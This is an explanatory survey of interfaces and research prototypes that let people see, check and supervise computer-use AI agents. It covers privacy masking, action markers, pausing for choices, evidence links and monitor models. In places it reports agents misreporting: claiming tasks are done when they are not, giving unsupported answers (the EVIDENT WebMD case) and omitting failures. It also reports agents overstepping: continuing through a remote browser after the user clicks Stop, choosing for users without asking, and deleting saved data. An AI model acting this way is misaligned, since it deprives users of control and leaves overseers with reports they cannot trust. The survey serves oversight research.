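PrivWeb shows the user each item it detects by drawing a box around it for about three seconds and listing it in a side panel. The box is yellow, orange or red, depending on how sensitive the item is. PrivWeb does nothing more for names, addresses and other less sensitive items. If it detects financial details, identity numbers, online identities or e-mail addresses, it also pauses the agent until the user clicks "Allow" or "Deny". The user can also click any element the agent interacts with to hide it from then on.

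PrivWeb draws boxes only around the private information it detects, so users can't tell whether a page without boxes contains nothing private or the detector couldn't read it. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 2,189 private items from 107 browsing sessions, and its accuracy averaged 75.4%. It was perfect on addresses and health information but reached only 71.1% on online identities and 72.5% on identity numbers, two of the types that are supposed to pause the agent. GPT-4o reached 82.1%, but using it would mean sending the private page to an outside company, which PrivWeb is designed to prevent. The detector also took an average of 6.4 seconds per page. It cannot read PDFs embedded in a page, so if the teacher opened the exam scores in a browser, none of the names would have boxes around them.

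Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people use three versions: the full one, one that displayed the warnings but gave no control, and one with neither. Each person did six tasks, such as downloading payment receipts from a university's finance site. Warnings without control frustrated people more than the full version did, and one participant said of them, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." People rated the full version higher than the one with neither feature for limiting the disclosure of personal information and for reducing their concerns, and they didn't report more mental effort. Thirteen of the 14 preferred the full version.

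These results describe how protected people felt. The study did not test whether they knew what the agent had received, and the version they liked best had a detector that made many mistakes. Ratings of perceived control did not differ significantly between the versions (*p* = 0.06). This is odd because control is the tool's main addition, but 14 people may be too few to show a difference. Participants also ignored or misunderstood warnings that contained raw code or web addresses, and did better with labels such as "Tsinghua University personal transcript". Zhang and colleagues report in one place that participants seldom used the option to hide something themselves, and in another that nobody used it.

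### CAPED: masks drawn for the agent

In *CAPED*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter can't decide what to hide by sensitivity alone. If a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob, the agent needs that photo and that contact, but not the neighbouring photos or the previews of other conversations. CAPED first makes a short list of the applications and subjects the task requires. At each step it identifies the kind of screen, divides the screenshot into pieces of text, icons and images, and decides which to send. It is meant to run on the phone, though Shen and colleagues tested it on other computers.

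When CAPED hides an image, it covers it with a blue-grey block that has a border and an eye icon. It replaces names with placeholders. Unlike PrivWeb's boxes, these marks are in the copy that goes to the remote model. The display on the user's phone doesn't change, so the user sees none of the routine masking.

CAPED involves the user only if the agent tries to act on a masked area. It can then prompt the user to reveal the area for that one action, and it records the event. The record is useful, but it covers only these exceptions. Most of what the model sees is content that CAPED classified as harmless or necessary and sent without prompting the user. No one has shown that the prompts work, either. In the recorded runs, they came up only a few times, software approved them automatically, and Shen and colleagues found no clear case in which a reveal helped the task.

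To test the masking itself, they planted private facts in 28 tasks and ran each task under five conditions. Another model then judged which of the irrelevant facts someone could infer from the whole sequence of screenshots. Each fact *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ from 1 to 3, with 3 for matters such as health or finance, and λᵢ is 1 if the fact leaked and 0 if it didn't. The leakage rate of a run is

Σ *w*ᵢλᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

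so 0 means that nothing leaked and 1 that everything did. Shen and colleagues averaged this only over runs in which the agent completed the task, since an agent that fails early never reaches the private screens.

| Condition | Tasks fully completed, of 28 | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24 | 0.766 |
| Names and other text replaced only | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without checking individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
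| CAPED without working out what the task needs | 9 | 0.028 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

Replacing text alone hardly reduced leakage, because photos, thumbnails and recommendations reveal so much. The version with the lowest leakage hid too much and completed only nine tasks. Full CAPED looks like the best compromise, but it did worse than its average on the nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, where it reduced leakage only from 0.433 to 0.347. Those applications are the closest to what people really use, and they show private and relevant items side by side.

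CAPED also treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public and sends it unmasked. Shen and colleagues describe this as a choice to favour getting tasks done, not as a guarantee of privacy. A user who knew that CAPED hides family photos in the gallery couldn't tell that it was hiding nothing in an application it didn't recognise.

### MaskClaw: when the filter asks

*MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that chooses one of three outcomes for each screenshot: Allow, Mask or Ask. The filter makes this choice on the user's device or on a server that the user's organisation controls. It uses stored rules about the application, the recipient and the user's role, because the same number can be routine in an expense claim but private when it is a bank balance.

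MaskClaw pauses the agent and gives the user a reason only under Ask. Under Mask, it blurs or replaces part of the image and the agent carries on without a prompt. How much users learn about the filtering therefore depends on how well MaskClaw recognises when it should ask, and it does this badly. On 832 test cases built from reconstructed screens with invented data, it asked in about 38% of the 80 cases that called for a question. It let through 19.6% of the cases it should have masked, and made the right choice 71.7% of the time overall.

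Masking data instead of asking the user was among the three most common errors. It keeps the data private but takes a decision away from the user, who may never learn there was one to make. A model can also ask too often. When Zhao and colleagues gave a cloud model the full context, it asked in 97% of the cases that needed a question, but it asked so often in other cases that it was right only 16.6% of the time overall. It also had to receive every raw screenshot before it could decide. No real users took part in these tests, so we don't know how many questions people would tolerate.

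### AudAgent: a map of where the data goes

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) monitors data as it moves between the parts of an agent. It opens a browser page with a live diagram of the user, the program that runs the agent, the language model and any outside tools, with arrows for the messages between them. A panel beside it lists the data in each message, with likely violations in red and safe practices in green. AudAgent can also block a message.

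In the main demonstration, a user set a rule that certain private e-mail addresses must not go to outside tools, then asked an agent to complete the contact details of a friend called Bob. The agent included Bob's address in a web search, and AudAgent highlighted the arrow showing this in red. Unlike the three filters, which deal only with what the model receives, AudAgent also shows users where the information goes next.

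In AudAgent, green means that the AI company's privacy policy allows a practice, but a user could easily take it to mean that the data stayed private. AudAgent checks messages against that policy, as well as the user's own rules, after several language models have turned the policy into a form that software can test. Sending Bob's details to Claude counted as acceptable because Anthropic's policy permits it.

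AudAgent also misses many private items, which would then raise no alarm. Zheng and colleagues tested its detector on two sets of 100 texts, and it found 75% of the private items in one and 52% in the other. The F1 scores, which combine completeness and precision, were 0.80 and 0.57. In their measurements, AudAgent took about four seconds to start and then added a small delay of half a second or less per task.

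AudAgent's main limitation for computer-use agents is that it analyses only text. Zheng and colleagues note that software could convert images to text first, but they did not test this. When an agent sends a screenshot of the teacher's desktop to a model, the diagram could show that a message went out, but the check could miss the names in the mail window.

### The price of hiding and the price of showing

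Masking makes agents worse at their work. Shen and colleagues ran an agent on 116 phone tasks unrelated to privacy, and it completed 77 without CAPED and 64 with it. They inspected the 19 tasks that newly failed and found that the altered image had often led the agent down a different path, or the agent had run out of steps. A mask over a needed button was rarely the main cause. But in one of the tests with planted data, CAPED covered the thumbnails that the agent needed to find a receipt in Google Photos. The phone's owner would see the receipt and wonder why the agent could not. Showing the owner the masked image would at least explain the failure.

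The way a filter masks the screen makes a large difference to both privacy and the agent's accuracy. When Cen and colleagues covered sensitive regions crudely, GPT-5-mini recognised 16% fewer private items, while an agent called GUI-Owl-7B chose the correct action 34% less often. When they separated the screen into elements and left the ones needed for the task unmasked, recognition fell by 31% and correct actions by only 10%, though GPT-5-mini still recognised more than half of the private items.

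Reviewing everything the agent has seen takes time and attention. The tasks on which Zhang and colleagues tested their detector took 19 steps on average. If each step produced one screenshot and the user spent five seconds on it, checking them all would take over a minute and a half, on a task the user delegated to save time. One of their participants remarked that someone who has to supervise constantly might as well do the task. A short list of exceptions, like PrivWeb's panel, is much easier to read, but it includes only what the detector finds. The full log includes every image, but hardly anyone will read it. The interface should probably show the exceptions by default, keep the full log one click away, and clearly mark any page the detector could not check.

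Even people who look at every screenshot may misjudge what it reveals. Cen and colleagues showed 16 people the complete screenshots of an agent's work for an invented user and asked which kinds of private information might be at risk. Thirteen rated the overall risk as high when nothing was masked, and five did with masking. But in 32% of the cases in which they rated the risk for some characteristic as low or were unsure, the models had inferred that characteristic correctly. The gap between people's ratings and the models' inferences was widest for characteristics like interests and occupation. A model can infer these from a row of application icons and a few past searches, so an interface can't flag them by drawing a box around one part of the screen.

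## How can an interface show where the agent is acting, including when the user is not watching?

A log of screenshots can show the teacher what was on the screen when the agent typed Dana's score, but only after the score is in the spreadsheet. To stop a wrong entry, the teacher has to know where the agent is working while there is still time to step in.

An interface can show where the agent will click before it does, because the program that carries out the model's actions receives the location first. Most displays, however, appear during or after the action. That is soon enough for a change to a spreadsheet cell, which the teacher can correct the next day, but too late to stop an e-mail to a parent.

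### Marks on the screen

With only one pointer on the screen, a user can't easily tell the agent's movements from their own, so OpenAI's Codex draws separate cursors. Codex can work in several Mac applications at once without bringing them to the front, and MacStories watched it scroll and click through a chat program, a social media timeline and a newsreader in parallel. Each cursor shows which window the agent is in and roughly where it is acting. The cursor can wiggle while the model is thinking, which helps a user tell a slow agent from one that has stopped.

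A moving cursor gives a little warning of the next click, probably too little for anyone to react. The "playful paths" that MacStories admired don't make the cursor's destination easier to guess. The cursor takes its colour from the wallpaper, so the colour doesn't indicate whether the agent is only reading or about to change something. Users also can't see a cursor in a covered window, or anything the agent does by script.

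*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that also marks where the agent clicks and prints the keys it presses. Printed keystrokes are most useful for shortcuts, which can change a document without any visible click. But if the agent sends a message's text and the Enter key in one batch, the user reads the message at about the time it goes out. A click marker also appears late, and it shows only where the agent clicked, not whether the button responded.

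A highlight on the agent's next target is the only marker that can appear early enough for the user to stop the action. The program draws a box around the button, waits a second and then clicks. These waits add a minute to a 60-step task.

The highlight can also be out of date before it appears. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a system that monitors the screen while an agent's model works out its next step. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, which would have hit an orange one. A box drawn at those coordinates would have correctly shown where the click would land, but not which swatch the agent had chosen. NightWatch compared the target with the current screen and discarded the click, and the agent's next attempt solved the game. In another case, a server on a dashboard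 turned red about a second after the agent began reasoning about a different one, and NightWatch made the agent start again from the new screen. An interface that highlights targets needs the same kind of check just before the click.

The cursor, the marker and the box would not have revealed the error in Dana's score, because all three would have pointed to the correct cell while the agent typed the wrong number into it.

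### Live views

A live view shows the agent's whole working area, so the user can see both where an action happens and what effect it has. OpenWork's panel and Gemini's preview on the Mac are live views. In Chrome, Gemini's "auto browse" feature works in its own browser tab. At the feature's launch in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) described a glow around that tab, a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, and a side panel that listed each step. The user could visit other sites while Gemini worked, and the badge would still show which tab it was using, but the user would no longer see what it was doing there.

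A live view prevents a mistake only if the user is looking at it and reacts before the agent's next action. It is better at limiting the damage, because the user can stop the agent after one wrong entry instead of twenty. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and warns that the built-in safeguards are no substitute for it. That advice is hard to reconcile with the feature's main attraction, which is that the user can do something else while it runs.

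Google relies on prompts for steps that are hard to undo. Gemini is meant to prompt the user before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. It may hand the browser back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. If it needs the user, "Check your task" appears at the top of the browser, whichever tab is open. Unlike the glow, these prompts come before the action, but they depend on Gemini identifying the step as sensitive.

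### When control starts and ends

The first time Claude Code uses the computer in each turn, it notifies the user that Claude is using the computer and that pressing Esc will stop it. A second notification appears when Claude has finished. According to Anthropic, Esc works from anywhere and aborts the current action immediately. Claude Code also intercepts the key press so that a malicious page can't use it to dismiss a dialog. Stopping doesn't reverse what Claude has already done. The first notification appears only once per turn and doesn't name the application, so a user who was away when it appeared has to look at the screen to find out where Claude is acting.

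Claude Code also lets only one session control the computer at a time. If a second session tries, it gets an error that identifies the first, so the user doesn't have to work out which one is moving the pointer. The first session keeps this lock until it exits, even after its task ends, so the error may appear when Claude is idle.

The start of a task is clearer in Chrome because the user triggers it. Gemini presents a plan and does nothing in the browser until the user reads it and clicks "Start Task".

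The end of an agent's activity is harder to show accurately. Google warns that Gemini may confirm that a task is done when it isn't. The "Stop" button can also mislead users when the work comes from Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use Chrome for its tasks. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Gemini stops browsing there but looks for another way to continue, which may be a remote browser on a different machine. The user, seeing no more activity in the tab, could reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped. To cancel the whole task, they have to click a different "Stop" in Spark's text box.

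Since May 2026, people have been able to send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate a locked Mac, so OpenAI has had to design a notice for when the user is away. A picture in MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press a key or click to unlock. According to OpenAI, Codex unlocks the Mac temporarily but covers every display, and any local keyboard or pointer input locks it again. A colleague walking past can see that an agent is working but can't see the owner's documents, and the owner can't see where Codex is clicking. OpenAI advises users to cancel the task if Codex starts working in the wrong window, but they can't follow that advice from a covered screen. OpenAI also notes that changes Codex makes in desktop applications may not appear in its review pane until the application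 has saved them to disk.

### Small displays for background work

In most background work, which falls between these cases, the user is at the computer but busy with something else. Chang and colleagues surveyed 15 people who used generative AI tools and observed three specialists in computer-use agents. Twelve of the 15 turned to other work during long or complex jobs. Because the tools showed little about their progress, people kept switching back to check, one of them "constantly". The specialists often had too much feedback, either dense text in a terminal or a mixture of screenshots, actions and reasoning.

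*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an interface should suit tasks that run for an hour while the user checks on them for a few seconds at a time. Its desktop prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small pill at the edge of the workspace, with a label, a status and one main button. If nothing needs attention, the pill fades to half-transparent after three seconds. Hovering over it opens a card with more detail. Orvlet's questions stay at the edge until the user reads or dismisses them. They don't take over the keyboard, so text meant for a manuscript can't end up in the agent's reply box.

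Jin and colleagues have not tested Orvlet with users, and their examples are undemanding, such as background music, a countdown and a comparison of share prices. They also do not say what should happen when several tasks need the user's attention at once. Grouping the requests reduces interruptions, but an urgent request may have to wait behind a trivial one.

A phone screen has little room at its edge for a pill, and the agent either takes over the screen or works out of sight. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that people in its preliminary studies preferred a mixture of the two, with a view that appears only when needed, and that the best type of view depended on the task. The AgentLens agent therefore runs applications on a virtual display that the user doesn't see, and places an overlay on the user's own screen when it has to communicate. The overlay can show the application's full screen,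 part of it, or a small interface generated by the system.

In a controlled study with 21 people, 18 preferred AgentLens to the alternatives. It scored best on a standard usability questionnaire (1.94, where 1 is best and 7 is worst) and averaged 6.43 out of 7 for willingness to adopt it. These opinions about convenience don't show whether people noticed more of the agent's mistakes. The three kinds of picture may differ a good deal in how well they reveal mistakes. If an agent has misread a price, a piece of the real shopping page still shows the right one, whereas a generated card may repeat the misreading.

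### How Sidekick detects trouble

A pill or an overlay can call the user back only if some part of the system detects a problem. Sidekick uses a separate model for this, which runs alongside the agent and doesn't operate the computer itself. In the study, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 working in a virtual Mac, a simulated computer in its own window.

After each action, Sidekick sends screenshots from before and after it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images. Gemini checks whether the new screen matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. If it doesn't, Sidekick counts the action as an error. Usually the action had changed nothing on the screen or had changed the wrong thing.

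Sidekick then counts the errors in a row, *e*, and sets the colour of a small window that stays on top of the user's other work:

| Consecutive errors | Colour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *e* ≤ 3 | Green | The agent continues |
| *e* > 3 | Yellow | The agent continues |
| *e* > 6 | Orange | The agent continues |
| *e* > 8 | Red | Sidekick pauses the agent |

The window turns yellow after four failures in a row and red after nine. Chang and colleagues based these thresholds on the errors they saw while building the prototype. The window also shows a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a one-sentence summary of its progress.

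Counting only consecutive errors spares the user a warning each time the agent misses a button and tries again. This works for an agent that is stuck, but not for one that makes a single serious mistake and carries on. The window stays green after one wrong e-mail, for example. It would probably also stay green after Dana's 71, because the agent set out to enter a score and the cell now contains one.

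When the user returns to the agent's window, Sidekick keeps the agent paused and replays what it did. A synthesised voice describes the steps while the matching screenshots appear with the clicks and changes marked. Users can choose text instead. After the replay, green marks show earlier actions and blue marks show the latest. Green had a different meaning in the small window.

If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's messages aloud, adds clicking and typing sounds, and highlights the things the agent mentions. Gemini tags the words in each message that refer to an object or an action. Another Gemini model finds the tagged objects in the screenshot and returns a box for each. The speech software supplies the timing of each word, so the box can appear at the right moment. In an image-editing example, the agent reports that it has selected the cat and will now click the "generative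 fill" button. A box surrounds the cat from 0.3 to 1.1 seconds, a click marker appears at 3.9 seconds, and a box surrounds the button from 4.2 to 5.6 seconds. The boxes show the second model's interpretation of the words, which may differ from what the agent was looking at.

### The Sidekick experiment

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people recruited through their institution, with an average age of 22.6. Participants played a teaching assistant with two jobs. Their main job was to add and subtract two-digit numbers in a browser. They earned one point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The other job, which they could delegate, was to copy scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries.

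The researchers had instructed the agent to fill a column and then put two random errors into it. People earned 3 points for a correct entry and lost 12 for a wrong one. In pilot tests, people had ignored the errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided the agent when the penalty was larger.

The study compared four conditions. In the manual condition, participants did both jobs themselves. In the chat condition, they had the agent and an ordinary chat window showing its messages. The peripheral text condition added a small window with short summaries, always in the same colour. The fourth condition used the full Sidekick. Each participant worked through eight sessions of eight minutes. The first and last were manual, and the six in between used each of the three agent displays twice, in an order that varied between participants. The agent's window sat behind the arithmetic, so participants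 had to leave the main job to check on it.

| Average per session | Manual | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | – | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | – | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between jobs | – | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | – | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Rated workload, 0 to 100 | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

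The spreadsheet had about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat (*p* < .001), and significantly fewer than with peripheral text (*p* = .004). Scores on people's main task, arithmetic, did not differ significantly between the three displays. People also did not check more often or for longer with Sidekick.

The total score is less conclusive. Sidekick did better than peripheral text (*p* = .001), but its lead of about 14 points over chat was not significant (*p* = .079). The lead also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Correcting a wrong entry is worth 15 points because it removes a 12-point penalty and adds 3 points. Sidekick users made 1.2 fewer errors than chat users, which accounts for 18 points of their 19.5-point advantage on the spreadsheets. A smaller penalty would reduce that advantage.

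People rated Sidekick higher than either of the other displays for helping them do two jobs at once and notice errors in time. Their confidence and their ratings of trust and ease of use did not differ between the three displays. Some found Sidekick too busy. One participant preferred the plain chat and wanted only "a simple, on-demand color cue".

It isn't clear which of Sidekick's features helped participants notice the agent's errors. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two wrong entries may be too few to turn the window yellow, even if each takes several actions. The agent was making these errors on purpose, so the screen afterwards matched its own subgoal, and Gemini may not have flagged them. The thumbnail, the summary or the replay may have revealed the wrong numbers instead. One participant used the replay to look at the cell the agent had just edited. Chang and colleagues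 compared whole sets of features, so their results can't separate these explanations. Their participants were also young, the task was short and repetitive, and the agent's model dates from September 2025.

### Why an unchanging display reassured people

Average scores were lower with peripheral text than with chat alone, and the number of errors was about the same, even though peripheral text let people see the agent's progress without leaving their arithmetic.

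The peripheral window falsely reassured users because its colour stayed the same whether the agent was filling in correct scores or wrong ones. People expect a status window to alert them to problems, so they take a lack of change as a good sign. One participant said the window "made it seem everything was fine". Its text did change, but reading it takes the same attention as adding two-digit numbers, and another participant found it impossible to do both. Chat users had no such window to reassure them, so they had to check the spreadsheet to find out how it was going.

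Orvlet's faded pill, the badge on a Chrome tab and Sidekick's green could all have the same effect. Green means that Gemini has not found four failures in a row, but a busy user will take it to mean that the work is correct. Jin and colleagues recommend that an interface show when the agent cannot establish the current state of a task. On a colour display, that would mean giving steps the checking model couldn't judge their own colour instead of leaving them green.

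### Pausing when the user has a choice

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still make a choice the user would have wanted to make. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, the agent may find three at the same price, with different flavours and ratings, and put the first one in the basket. A display like Sidekick's would stay green because there is no error to count.

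Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave a browser agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week and found that it often made choices for them without asking. The agent, a modified version of the open-source TaxyAI running on GPT-4, reported that it had completed 484 tasks. It had completed 189 correctly and failed 113. In the remaining 182, it had made a choice without asking, either because the request lacked details such as a travel date (107 tasks) or because several options fitted the request equally well (75).

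In follow-up interviews, Peng and colleagues found that participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of these situations. The interviews covered twelve tasks with ambiguous choices, but no whole number out of twelve gives 95%, so it is unclear what the percentage is based on. The study also had only four participants, so the figure shouldn't be read as a precise rate. Still, people who don't know about the other options have no reason to object to the one chosen.

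The agent Morae pauses when the user has a choice to make. At each step, it first carries out the actions that any sensible choice depends on, such as sorting the results by price. It then answers yes-or-no questions about the request and the page, such as whether several items meet the user's criteria. If every answer is no, it carries on. If any answer is yes, it makes sure it has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed decision, gathering more if needed. It then pauses and generates a short form with the options, which the user fills in before the work continues.

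Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Of Morae's pauses, 59.7% came at the right moment, and it paused at 69.8% of the moments when it should have. The figures for OpenAI's Operator were 58.7% and 59.1%. Morae's extra caution lowered its success rate on tasks that needed no pause, where it completed 44.8% and Operator completed 55.5%. Both agents are old now, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents, but a system that asks more often will also tend to ask when it doesn't need to.

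Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI for nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae, about four compared with three for Operator and two for TaxyAI. Morae took longer, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI, mostly because it stopped to ask questions, but all ten people preferred it.

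### Users who cannot see the screen

A second cursor, a glowing tab, a window that turns yellow and a live view are all useless to users who rely on screen readers. Operator ran in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it, which participants couldn't explore with their own screen readers. They could easily give it instructions, but had to rely on its own account of the result. Morae works in the user's own browser, so their screen reader can read the page it has changed.

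Morae also replaces the visual marks with sounds for a click, typing and a successful action, and a different tone for when it needs an answer. Participants rated their awareness of the agent's actions at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for Operator and 3.5 for TaxyAI. One said that with Operator it was often unclear whether a change to the calendar had taken effect. A clicking sound conveys that the agent has clicked but not on what, so it gives less information than a click marker gives a sighted person. Spoken descriptions like Sidekick's could supply the missing detail, though they would compete with the screen reader's voice. Two participants asked for sounds they could customise and for vibration as an alternative.

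The pauses probably matter more to blind users than the sounds. A sighted person may notice the other bottles on the shopping page even if the agent never mentions them, and can still swap one for another. A blind user depends on the agent to mention them, and Morae failed to pause at the right moment in about 30% of the cases where it should have. One participant was happy for the agent to pause less often, but thought others would want more pauses because they find monitoring hard, and suggested letting users set the level.

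## How can an agent's stated reasons be linked to what it observed?

The teacher can tell from a second cursor or a clicking sound that the agent is working in Dana's row, but not where the number 71 came from. If the agent writes that it is entering Dana's score from the PDF, the teacher has only that statement to rely on unless the interface adds an evidence link. Software can produce such links in three ways, each of which proves something different.

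### Recorded, cited and matched links

The program that carries out the agent's actions can record which element each action targeted, what the agent typed and when. This is the only link that records what happened. The record can prove that the agent typed 71 into Dana's cell. Because the program also relays every observation, the record can prove that the PDF and the preview of the colleague's e-mail were both in the screenshot the model had just received, but it can't show which of them led the model to choose 71.

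In a cited link, the agent names a screenshot or region as its evidence. *SmartSnap* (2025) describes agents that learn to do this by submitting a short list of step numbers, each identifying one action and the screen that followed. It treats an agent's written summary as untrustworthy because the agent has an incentive to leave out failures. The agent can't alter the records it cites, but it still chooses which ones to include. For example, an agent that entered 29 scores correctly and one wrongly could cite only the 29 correct entries.

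Software can easily check that a cited record exists. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent has completed its task. Its software rejects any finding that cites a check the system never ran. This rules out invented sources, but a real screenshot may not support the sentence that cites it.

To make a matched link, a second model searches the record afterwards for something that fits the agent's statement. Sidekick makes matched links when it draws boxes around the things an agent mentions. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) makes them for whole web tasks. It gives GPT-5.4 the user's request, the agent's answer and the log, and asks for the pages and passages behind the answer. It then reopens those pages, repeats the agent's filters and scrolling, and highlights the passages in red.

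People had marked 211 pages as evidence across 96 tasks. HANSEL found 86% of them, and 80% of the pages it selected were among the 211. Reviewers accepted 446 of its 532 passages. Some of the others did not appear on the page, because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content. Even an accepted passage shows only that the page contains something relevant to the answer, since the agent may have got the answer elsewhere.

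Matched links are attractive because little of a typical log matters. The agents in those 96 tasks took about 12 steps each, and people needed only three of those steps to trace the answer. A model given every screenshot at once may miss the important one, so *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a model to score each screenshot's relevance to each requirement of the task and passes on only the most relevant images.

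### Linking one score to its source

Suppose the agent reaches another student, Leo, types 65 and writes "the PDF gives 65 for this student". A complete link would have these parts:

| Part | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "the PDF gives 65 for this student" | The agent |
| Source image | Screenshot 12, taken at 10:41:07 | The program |
| Region | Leo's row and the column headings | The agent or a second model |
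| Action | 65 typed into cell C14 at 10:41:15 | The program |
| Result | Screenshot 13, with 65 in C14 | The program |

When the teacher clicks the sentence, the interface opens screenshot 12 with a box around Leo's row and highlights cell C14. If the row shows 56, the teacher can see the mistake at once.

The box has to include enough context. A box around "65" alone wouldn't show whose score it is or which exam it is from. *AttriSwarm* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that marks evidence on presentation slides. Under this prompt, the model should mark the whole visible table, including its headers, if the evidence is in a table, and return an empty list if the slide contains no evidence. Without the empty-list option, a model might draw a box around whatever looked closest to evidence.

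The interface must also convert coordinates from the reduced screenshot to the full screen, or the box will appear in the wrong place. For example, in the reduced screenshot that Claude Code sends from a 16-inch MacBook Pro, the point (400, 300) corresponds to about (1008, 756) on the full screen.

Scrolling can break the link between a stated reason and what the agent observed. If the agent moves to the PDF's second page and the interface draws the old box over the live window, the box will surround another student's information. The interface can avoid this by drawing the box on the saved screenshot. HANSEL uses live pages so that people can explore them and correct the agent's work, but a website may have changed since the agent visited. For example, if someone has corrected a score overnight, the agent's entry may look wrong even though it was right when the agent made it.

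A screenshot can also be taken too early. The row may be blank if the program captures the PDF before it finishes loading, and the cell will show its old value if the program captures the spreadsheet before it updates. VeriCUA records whether each screenshot was taken before or after the action, and it doesn't accept an earlier one as proof of the result. Even a later screenshot proves only that 65 appeared in the cell. The software has to read the file to find out whether the spreadsheet was saved.

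Finally, the number may never have been visible on screen. If Leo is on the second page and the agent never scrolled there, no screenshot can support the statement. The interface should then show the statement without a link and with a note that no evidence was found. It should not label the number as invented, because the agent may have received the PDF's text through the accessibility tree. Links therefore need to support text as well as images.

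Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, measured how often agents give answers that their screenshots don't support. They wrote 220 tasks for real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, and listed what an agent would have to see to justify an answer to each. A model then checked the screenshots from every run. These are the results for the English tasks:

| Agent | Answer looked successful | Agent had also seen the required evidence | Evidence also supported the main claims |
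|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

One agent had to report what the medical website WebMD said about burnout. It gave a confident summary, although it had reached only a page of loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout". Across both languages, 12.7% of Gemini's runs ended in an answer that looked successful but lacked the required evidence. Three people reviewed 27 of these runs, and in 25 all three agreed that evidence was missing.

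The standard is strict, since an answer can be correct without being verified. The checking model also made mistakes. In one run, a product photo supported the answer, but the model's written description of the photo left out the relevant details. An interface that relied on such a model would sometimes label a well-supported statement as having no evidence.

A third status besides "supported" and "contradicted" would help when the evidence doesn't settle a question. VeriCUA can abstain in such cases. On a set of Android tasks, it reached a decision in 82% of cases and was right in 95% of those.

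### TACTILE: where each target came from

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes software that records unusually detailed links. It sits between an agent and the applications on a Mac. At each observation, it collects elements from the accessibility tree and, if necessary, text read from the screen image by optical character recognition (OCR). It can also add regions of the image that neither method can interpret.

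TACTILE turns this material into a ranked list of things the agent could act on, which Liu and colleagues call an action-grounded interface state. Each entry includes a source label, text or role, position, current state and the actions it allows. If OCR finds the word "Send" where the accessibility tree has a button, TACTILE can combine the two and keep both source labels.

Some sources give the software more information about a target than others. The accessibility tree can identify "Send" as an enabled button and may let TACTILE press it directly. OCR finds only the word and its position, and the word might be part of a message. TACTILE therefore uses the accessibility tree when it can, then OCR, and the image alone as a last resort.

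After an action that changes something, TACTILE observes the application again and looks for a sign of success, such as new text in a field or a closed dialog. If the sign is weak, it records the step as weakly supported instead of confirmed. This is better than the bare "OK" that many click and typing tools return.

For Leo's score, the log could show that the agent found cell C14 through the accessibility tree and that the cell contained 65 afterwards. It would not connect the 65 to the PDF, because TACTILE records the source of the agent's target, which was the cell. A designer would still need a cited or matched link between the number and the PDF.

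TACTILE's logs are meant for developers, who can use them to check whether a target was missing from the observation, ranked too low or operated incorrectly. Few teachers would read them, since scheduling one Zoom meeting produced 11 snapshots, one of which contained 468 elements.

Liu and colleagues tested whether TACTILE helps agents but did not study whether its records help people. Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with TACTILE and 41.1% without it. The gain was about 10 percentage points in applications with useful accessibility information and under 6 points in the others. They also report gains for three other agents, but those figures are upper bounds because they use the best result from several settings for each task.

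### *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*: a model reads the record

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a second model called a monitor reads such a detailed log. It looks for decisions that the user ought to check, cites evidence for each, and reports its findings to the user.

The method first splits the record into numbered pieces, each either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. Fixed rules then group the pieces into behaviours, each consisting of a demand, the agent's action and the response. The rules also group related behaviours by task and link the groups. The method uses no language model until the monitor reads the result, so every behaviour keeps exact pointers to the original record.

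All the tests used records of software engineering, and none used screenshots. The most realistic test used 100 sessions in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor received the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it.

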